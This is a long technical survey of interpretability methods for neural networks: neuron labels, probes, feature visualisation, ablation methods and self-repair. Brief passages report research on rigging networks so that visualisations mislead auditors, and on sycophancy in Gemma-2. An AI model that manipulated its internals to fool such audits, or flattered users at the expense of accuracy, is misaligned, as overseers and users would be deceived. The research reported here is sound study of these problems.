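The gallery fits all three descriptions equally well. To estimate recall, the researcher has to sample from the neuron's whole range of activation, including the weak end. Estimating precision requires looking for passages that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive, and a gallery of top examples contains none. The results also depend on the threshold. If only activations above 5.5 count, the recall of "baseball" rises from 20% to 100%. Whether that threshold is fair depends on whether the rest of the network uses the weaker activations.

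A component that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without overlap. With two neurons and two features, the feature directions might be $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. These are at right angles, and a simple calculation recovers both features perfectly, but the first neuron responds to both.

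Many recent language models have gated feed-forward neurons, which multiply a "gate" value by an "in" value. Either value can be positive or negative, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026) report in *GLUScope* that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. The product is positive when the signs match, so a gallery of the highest activations mixes two of the combinations and omits the other two.

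### One unit on several datasets

A component's label can also depend on which texts a researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. They took the final vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence and treated each of its 768 numbers as a unit. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

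To see how common this was, two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a unit, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighting of all 768 numbers), or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know which kind they were reading. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

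The patterns were real, since they appeared far more often than in random sentences. But they were not evidence that a unit represented anything in particular, because random directions produced them just as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed them mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and the four collections occupy separate regions of the space. Within one collection, the sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore form a cluster and resemble each other.

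Some trends did hold more widely. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the unit's activation rose. For the novels and the Wikipedia passages together, 7.4% did. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

The BERT result is about individual entries in the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each number separately. It does not automatically apply to feed-forward neurons. Each of those passes through a nonlinear function, which is a reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions.

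### Inputs made to order

Researchers can generate an image that strongly activates a unit instead of searching a collection for one. In this method, called feature visualisation, they typically start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to raise the unit's activation. The resulting image is often striking, and it appears not to depend on which images a dataset happens to contain.

An image generated to maximise a unit's activation may still look nothing like the inputs to which the unit normally responds. Leavitt and Morcos describe Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to images of random noise. The method may produce a plain grey square for this unit. Mid-grey is the most likely value for each pixel, so an all-grey image is the single most probable one, even though almost no actual sample of noise looks like that.

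In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built circuits into networks that made feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns with no connection to how the networks behaved on natural images. An auditor who relied on the visualisations could form a false idea of a network manipulated in this way.

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks nobody had manipulated also process visualisations very differently from natural images, so an explanation of what happens on the artificial image may not apply to a photograph. This finding is more relevant to ordinary networks than the result from the rigged network, which does not show that visualisations of ordinary networks are wrong. The researchers also proved that the set of functions that feature visualisation can reliably explain is extremely small and does not include neural networks in general. They suggest building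 networks with structural constraints to make the method more reliable.

### Selective units and important units

An accurate description of what a unit responds to does not show that the network depends on that unit. Morcos and colleagues tested for this dependence in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for small photographs of ten kinds of object (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet dataset. They ablated one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero, and measured how much the network's error rose.

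Morcos and colleagues ablated units to measure their importance and found little evidence that more selective units matter more. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the harm from ablation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating others. The results were similar when the selectivity index was replaced with a measure of information about all the classes, which answers the objection that the index undervalues units with broad responses.

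Two other objections concern ablation itself. If several units do the same job, removing one does little harm, even if the job is essential. Total error can also hide damage to particular classes. In a 2018 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, ablating a selective unit lowered accuracy for certain classes, though not always for the class it responded to most strongly. Gains on other classes often left overall accuracy about the same.

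Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided these problems by changing how much selectivity a network learned in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer, then over the layers. Training discourages selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and encourages it when $\alpha$ is positive.

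In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the average selectivity index was normally 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. Discouraging selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. With $\alpha = -3$, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was about 25%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 percentage points.

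Selectivity might have persisted in combinations of units, where the index would not measure it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two filter layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty reduced selectivity in general, though perhaps not near the output.

These classifiers can work well without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it learns. Classes are also quite abstract, and simpler kinds of selectivity may matter more. In a study by Ukita, ablating units selective for edge orientation did more harm than ablating less selective ones.

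In their essay on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos suggest how to turn a label into a testable claim. If a network relies on its curve-selective neurons, ablating them should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. Under the rival hypothesis that the network relies on combinations of neurons, removing the combination that represents curves should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

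### Readable information and used information

Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to test whether information spread over many units can be decoded. A probe might learn to predict from a layer's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb.

A probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself learned in training. A flexible probe trained on enough examples can memorise that "table" is usually a noun, provided the activations identify the word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "table" might always belong to category 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with each word. Suppose one probe scores 95% on parts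 of speech and 90% on the control task, while another scores 94% and 65%. The second probe's result is much better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

A control task does not show whether the model uses the information. For this, Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing in 2021. They trained a linear probe, found the direction $w$ in activation space on which it relied, and removed that direction from each activation vector $h$:

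$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

One experiment tested whether a model's predictions depended on a property that a linear probe could find in its activations. The researchers took the probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1, and removed the component along it from each activation vector $h$, giving $h - (h \cdot w)w$. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. They then trained a new probe on the altered vectors and repeated the removal until no linear probe could find the property. They ran the rest of the model on the final vectors and compared the change in its predictions with the change caused by removing the same number of random directions. The original probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the predictions changed.

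Amnesic probing can miss a property that a later layer uses in a nonlinear form, because the procedure may leave that form intact. The removed directions may also carry other information that tends to go with the property, so a change in the predictions could be due to the loss of either. Still, amnesic probing is an intervention, unlike ordinary probing, and Shi and colleagues, like Huang, rank claims tested by intervention above those that rest on a probe. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that ordinary probes can give plausible-looking results even on networks with random weights.

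### The case that most neurons are describable

By 2023, many researchers had given up on describing individual neurons. In one large project that year, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. The field largely turned from describing neurons to training separate dictionaries of features.

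Cammarata, who worked on that project, has since argued that this was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

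Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to neurons coming to respond to more inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these inputs unrelated. Cammarata also attributes the messy late layers of early image models mainly to their architecture, so results from such models may be a poor guide to current ones. That caution would apply, for example, to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which found that combinations of neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons.

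Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one job. A "Titanic" neuron, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure is also not comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which came from a test of how well an explanation predicted the neuron's activation, so some of the difference must arise because the two figures measure different things.

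The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step of the model's processing raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The study also found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. These results are a good reason to concentrate on strong activations, though a small rise in average error could hide serious damage to a rare ability. They do little to justify the usual gallery, which shows perhaps twenty of the 300 million tokens in the top 3% of a 10-billion-token corpus.

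AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested. In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In the simulation test, they ablated a neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. New text written using the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token corpus.

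The detection score is the least informative of these, because random text is an easy contrast. In the invented baseball example, the description "sport" fits all the passages with strong activations and only 5% of random ones. A judge using it would be right 97.5% of the time on an even mixture of the two, although the neuron is inactive on 96% of passages about sport. A harder test would use passages that nearly fit the description. Writing text to fit the description and finding that it activates the neuron shows that the description captures something the neuron responds to, but not everything.

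The simulation test is much stronger, since the predicted activations have to be close enough to the real ones to work in their place in the model. But the 73% is a proportion, so it does not indicate how much the model depended on the neuron. A description could also pass by correctly predicting when the neuron fires, even if it were wrong about how later layers use the output. The test also does not establish which task the model performs worse on without the neuron, or whether that task is affected more than others.

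Tigges and colleagues study the neuron's role separately, by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They group the results into "modes" and report that most neurons have a single mode or one that far outweighs the rest in causal importance. This part of the study includes baselines with random directions, the same comparison that undermined the labels in BERT. The 95% detection score, by contrast, is relative to random text. High description scores alone are weak evidence of a role in the computation, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) makes this argument about learned features.

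All of these figures also depend on the choice of texts, as the BERT labels did. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but asks which prompts and documents it used, and proposes trying the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. Someone checking a model for safety would care most about unexpected responses to inputs like these.

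Neurons can also look more polysemantic than they are when researchers consider only what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel writer is John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

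In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the model steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This kind of steering shows what a neuron's output can do when researchers supply it, but not whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on that neuron.

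## Ablation and whether a component is needed

Ablation is the usual test of whether a model's ordinary behaviour depends on a component. The measured effect depends heavily on what researchers put in the component's place.

### What replaces the component

Researchers cannot simply delete a component from the middle of a calculation, because later layers need some number or vector where its activation used to be. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the effect of ablating a component $\mathcal{A}$ of a model $\mathcal{M}$ as

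$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}) - \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}$ is the altered model and $\mathcal{P}$ is a chosen measure of performance. Li and Janson use a loss, which is higher when the outputs are worse, so a positive $\Delta$ means that the ablation did harm. They compare several replacements, including these four:

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Question it answers |
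|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | The component's average activation over many inputs | What happens if later layers get its usual output, but nothing about this input? |
| Resample | Its activation on another input, chosen at random | What happens if later layers get information about the wrong input? |
| Optimal | The constant vector that gives the lowest loss | How well could the rest of the model do, unchanged, with no information about the input from this component? |

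The answers differ because an ablation both removes information about the input, which Li and Janson call deletion, and inserts false or incoherent information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers work properly for values in that range. Mean ablation sets the value to 10 and removes only the variation. Zero ablation also removes the average of 10, which puts the model into a state that never occurred in training. Any resulting mistakes may come from the unfamiliar value and not from the missing information.

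Mean ablation has problems too. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons, plotted together, always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, so mean ablation sets the neurons to a pair of values they never have together. If researchers average only over prompts for one task, the mean still includes whatever the component contributes equally to all of them, such as a signal that the text contains a repeated list.

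Optimal ablation never does more harm than any other method that ignores the input. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture cannot do better on average than the best constant in it. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra harm from the other methods to spoofing. They compared the methods on a task where GPT-2 small must supply the right name at the end of a sentence. For the median component (a head or a feed-forward layer), the harm from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the harm from zeroing, 33.0% of the harm from mean ablation and 17.7% of the harm from resampling. By this measure, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component.

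The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Many researchers favour counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on the same sentence with different names, and so disturbs little else. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components agreed most closely with counterfactual ablation's (a rank correlation of 0.907), followed by mean ablation and resampling (about 0.83) and zero ablation (0.590). Optimal ablation takes more work, since researchers have to search for the best constant separately for each component and task, and even the best constant may slightly distort what later layers compute.

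### Five heads in the copying task

Huang zero-ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in the "river lamp stone cloud" copying task. The study is mainly about how such an experiment can go wrong, and the first error was in the code.

Each head in a GPT-2 layer produces a short vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which mixes them. To remove one head, the code has to zero that head's slice before the mixing. Huang checked an existing program and found that its hook (code that intercepts a model's activations as it runs) zeroed a slice of the same size after the mixing. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, $a$ and $b$, and the output matrix turns them into $(a+b,\ a-b)$. Zeroing the first head before the mixing gives $(b, -b)$, which does not depend on $a$. Zeroing the first number after the mixing gives $(0,\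 a-b)$, which still depends on $a$ and has lost part of the second head's contribution.

The misplaced hook produced a full set of plausible-looking results, and a bar chart of them would not have revealed the mistake. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with it had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. Huang's corrected program includes automatic tests that check that the hook changes only the requested slice.

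The next problem was how to measure performance. GPT-2 small got none of a set of additions such as "Q: 7+12=" right, so its accuracy on them could not fall any further. It got nearly all the copying prompts right, but accuracy on those would reveal only large damage. If an ablation lowers the probability of "cloud" from 0.6 to 0.4, accuracy stays the same as long as "cloud" is still the most likely word. Huang therefore measured the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which can change in both cases. It averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.0006.

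Picking the five largest effects out of 144 also favours heads whose effects the experiment overestimated by chance. To avoid this, Huang chose the heads on 100 copying prompts, the discovery set, and measured their effects on 100 others, the held-out set. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets had a correlation of 0.974, so chance played little part. On the held-out prompts, ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66.

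That number means little until we know what ablating other heads would do. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 that included none of the chosen five but had the same number of heads in each layer. The second comparison matters because ablating any head may do more harm in some layers than in others. The *p*-value is the share of random sets that did at least as well as the chosen one, with one added to both the number of such sets and the total, so the lowest value 1,000 draws can give is about 0.001. Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads.

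| Model and measure | Chosen heads | Middle 90% of control sets | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, harm to copying, against random heads | 0.412 | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small, harm to copying, against heads in the same layers | 0.412 | 0.001 to 0.098 | 0.001 |
| GPT-2 small, harm to copying minus harm to addition | 0.139 | −0.130 to 0.163 | 0.078 |
| DistilGPT2, harm to copying, against random heads | 0.586 | −0.026 to 0.231 | 0.001 |
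| DistilGPT2, harm to copying minus harm to addition | 0.492 | −0.159 to 0.222 | 0.001 |

The five heads of GPT-2 small clearly matter more to copying than other heads do, but the experiments did not show that they matter to copying in particular. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums, by about 0.27, and the difference of 0.139 between the two tasks was within the range for random heads. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the harm to copying again exceeded both sets of controls, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056, with a *p*-value of 0.274. In DistilGPT2 the difference exceeded the controls, so the negative result applies to GPT-2 small and not to the method. Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean ablation, so some of the measured harm could be spoofing.

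### Why a null result does not show that a component is idle

Researchers often treat a small ablation effect as informative too. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a large drop in performance as a sign that a component is indispensable, and a negligible change as a sign that it is dispensable. The second inference holds if "dispensable" means only that the model can do without that one component while everything else is in place. A negligible change does not show that the component was doing nothing, or that the model could lose it along with several others.

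Ablating components one at a time can miss causes that back each other up. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives Judea Pearl's version of a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. If either rifleman had held fire, the other would still have killed the prisoner. A researcher who ablated the riflemen one at a time would therefore find no effect and might conclude that neither had anything to do with the death. Ablating the captain would save the prisoner, so the same test would detect the captain's role but miss the riflemen's. *Enablers and Inhibitors in Causal Justifications of Logic Programs* (2016) calls each shot a contributory cause, because the death would depend on it if the other rifleman did not shoot.

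Philosophers call this overdetermination and distinguish it from preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates preemption with two assassins, one of whom lowers his gun when he sees the other pull her trigger, but would have fired if she had not. In both overdetermination and preemption, a shot causes the death, but the death does not depend on that shot, because the victim would have died anyway.

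Mueller applies the distinction to neural networks. Overdetermination could arise if two neurons both drive a third whose response levels off, so either alone can bring it near its maximum. Preemption occurs when a later component takes over only if an earlier one fails. Suppose head A adds 3 to the right answer's logit lead over its nearest rival, and the rest of the model subtracts 1. Head B adds nothing while A works but adds 2.5 if A is missing. Head C adds 2 if both A and B are missing.

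| Heads removed | Margin | Measured effect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 1 = 2 | – | Right |
| A | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| B, C, or both | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | Right |
| A and B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | Right |
| A, B and C | −1 | 3 | Wrong |

Head A contributes 3 in the intact model, but ablating it alone has an effect of 0.5, and ablating either backup alone has no effect. Accuracy doesn't change until all three heads are ablated.

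In 2019, Michel et al. and Voita et al. found early evidence of spare capacity in real transformers: they could remove most attention heads from trained models with little loss of quality. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that Voita et al. had the model learn during training which heads to keep. The rest of the network could then adjust to losing the others, which it can't do when a researcher ablates a head in a finished model. Neither result shows that the removed heads did nothing, because if two heads do the same job, a researcher can prune either one, and the choice may be arbitrary.

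### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed later layers compensating for an ablated one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

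For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally push down the logit of the leading answer, pushed it down less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of what the logit had lost.

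Wang and colleagues had earlier found backup heads in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict names, and had suggested that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training, which could lead the network to develop spare components. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and still compensated for ablated components.

The meaning of an ablation's effect depends on whether a later component takes over the ablated component's job or only stops cancelling its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a component that adds some amount to a logit and a later one that responds by cancelling 70% of it. If the first adds 1, the second subtracts 0.7 and the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the first also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by 0.3. Nothing has taken over the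 first component's job, and 0.3 is a fair measure of what its output contributed in the intact model. With a true backup, the logit could fall by 0.3 even though the ablated component had contributed the full 1, because the backup would supply the other 0.7.

Cancellation of this kind is common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so −0.2 is a large value. The pattern was absent early in training and developed gradually. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed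 the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. In these models, ablating a layer should therefore also remove much of the correction that follows it. GPT-2 does not have the pattern, so this correction cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after ablating single heads, on a million tokens of ordinary training text instead of a narrow set of prompts. They define it as

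$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head had been adding 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original contribution, so that the model did better without the head.

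Some of it involves no other head or neuron at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual vector by a measure of its size, in a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the divisor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no other component responds, then

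$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a logit is 15, a head had been adding 0.5 to it, and the divisor ratio is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This is another reason to avoid zero ablation, which can change the size of the residual vector the most. In one case, zeroing a head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been adding to it.

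Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair in circuit research, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components, though, may be wrongly included or excluded. They also observe informally that induction heads do not seem to be repaired. If so, ablation may be more reliable for copying than for many other tasks.

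Larger models may have more spare capacity. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model tell apart two senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They disabled heads that attended strongly to the first word of these phrases, and compared the damage with that from disabling other heads in the same layers. The effect was about 30 times larger in Pythia-14M than in Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads. In the last layers of Pythia-410M, it was indistinguishable from the effect of disabling the other heads. Yet the larger model's heads looked more like specialists, because many of them still attended to the informative word when Rivière and Trott moved it or changed its part of speech. They suggest that the functions of the larger model's heads overlap.

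A part of the network can be enough to produce a behaviour without being needed for it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, in a Gemma-2 model. They prompted the model to agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict, and found eight directions in activation space for each case. Adding each set of directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval, 86% for warmth and 40% for avoiding conflict. They then removed the directions from a sycophantic run to test whether the model needed them. On a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of zeroing the whole layer, the change in the model's predictions never exceeded 0.07.

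Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly, but the low scores exaggerate the redundancy somewhat. Zeroing a whole layer is about as destructive as an ablation can be, so even a substantial change might look small in comparison. They also removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could have got the same information from earlier positions.

### What damage does not show

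A large effect is better evidence than a small one, but it does not show what the component computes. Induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer, so the three of Huang's five heads that are in the first layer of GPT-2 small cannot be induction heads of the usual kind. They might supply the information about preceding tokens that induction heads use, or do something so basic that removing it harms many tasks, which would fit the harm to addition. Huang makes no claim about what any of the five compute.

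In a firing squad, the execution depends on the captain's signal, but the captain does not fire a shot. Similarly, ablating an early component in a network often has a large effect because later components depend on its output. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers changed the answer a great deal even though these layers had almost no direct effect on the answer's logit.

A narrower intervention than removing a component's output can reveal more about its function. Rivière and Trott set their heads' query and key matrices to zero, which stopped the heads from choosing positions by content but still let them pass information forward. The damage in Pythia-14M therefore came from the loss of that choice, which supports the claim that where the heads attend matters for telling word senses apart. The result does not show whether the heads are specialised for ambiguous words,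 since the same attention could help the model interpret an unambiguous word, such as "pork" in "marinated pork".

### Removing several components together

Ablating components together can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss. This requires comparing the joint damage with the sum of the single effects. If two heads do separate work, ablating either one might lower performance by 1 point, and ablating both might lower it by 2. If each head can compensate for the loss of the other, ablating either one might have no effect, while ablating both lowers performance by 3 points. If the heads form a chain, with the second relying entirely on the first, ablating either one might lower performance by 3 points, and ablating both might still lower it by only 3.

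*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) ablated a group of components in transformers trained to sort. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1% when a single component was ablated and by 43.8% when all of them were ablated together. The paper attributes this 14-fold difference to redundancy. But if 14 components did separate work and ablating each one lowered accuracy by 3.1%, ablating them all would also lower it by about 43%, so the ratio is not enough to establish redundancy without the size of the group.

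*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablated all 15 pairs among six heads in a transformer that classifies jets of particles. It took joint damage below the sum of the two individual effects as the sign of redundancy, reasoning that each head partly compensates when the other is missing. But compensation makes the individual effects small, so the joint damage exceeds their sum. Joint damage below the sum is more typical of heads that form a chain, or of a measure that has reached its floor.

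Components that share work can also look like backups for one another if the only measure is whether the answer changes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, in cases where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promoted the answer from training. For 85.5% of the questions on which ablating the whole group changed the answer, no single ablation changed it. Ablating single heads still reduced the answer's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits, so each head was making its own contribution, usually too small to change the answer alone. In PaliGemma 3B, a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

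This agrees with Mueller's 2024 assessment that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not true overdetermination. He also noted that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so a continuous measure can detect each one.

Testing every combination of components is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and about 481 million sets of five. For preemption, Mueller suggests ablating the components already known to matter and then searching again, since ablating the backups should now have an effect. This doesn't work for overdetermination, because no single ablation has an effect from which to start the search. He also recommends injecting a component's activation where it is normally inactive and checking whether the behaviour appears. This test would detect either of two overdetermining components, since each can produce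 the behaviour alone.

Researchers can also choose the group on other grounds. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used a model's weights alone to sort heads into communities, then separately mean-ablated five induction heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. The first two effects did not sum to the third, which the study treats as evidence of redundancy within the community.

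Large groups need controls even more than single heads do, because removing enough of any network will break it. Fair controls also become harder to find as the group grows. The study compared each community with an equal number of heads from the same layers, but in some layers most of the heads belonged to the community, so in Pythia-2.8B, 222 of the 443 control heads had to come from the community itself. This overlap probably makes the community look less special than it is.

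A null result is more convincing when it holds across many different ablations. Kendiukhov found that removing the heads that best matched known gene regulation hardly affected Geneformer's score, and tried 13 conditions, including ablating whole layers and matched random heads. Scrambling the attention patterns and ablating feed-forward layers also had no clear effect on the score. A small group of heads is therefore unlikely to hold the information that the score depends on. Ablating the best-matching heads did change the model's outputs 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads, so those heads were doing something, but the test did not measure what.

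## When a component counts as specialised for a task

Removing the first layer of a language model ruins its arithmetic, but it ruins everything else too, so nobody would call that layer an arithmetic component. The claim that a component specialises in a task has three parts:

- **Selectivity.** The component responds more strongly to inputs from this task than to others.
- **Need.** Ablating it harms the task more than ablating similar components chosen at random.
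- **Specificity.** Ablating it harms this task more than other tasks of comparable difficulty.

Let $H(c, t)$ be the harm to task $t$ from ablating component $c$. Need means $H(c,t) > H(r,t)$ for random components $r$ of the same kind and number. Specificity means $H(c,t) > H(c,u)$ for each comparison task $u$.

A component can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Many of the selective units that Morcos and colleagues ablated mattered little to the network's performance. Huang's five heads were necessary for copying in GPT-2 small, but perhaps just as necessary for addition. A head could also be specific to a task without being selective for it, if it writes the same thing into the residual stream on every input but later layers use that output only for that task.

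### Single and double dissociation

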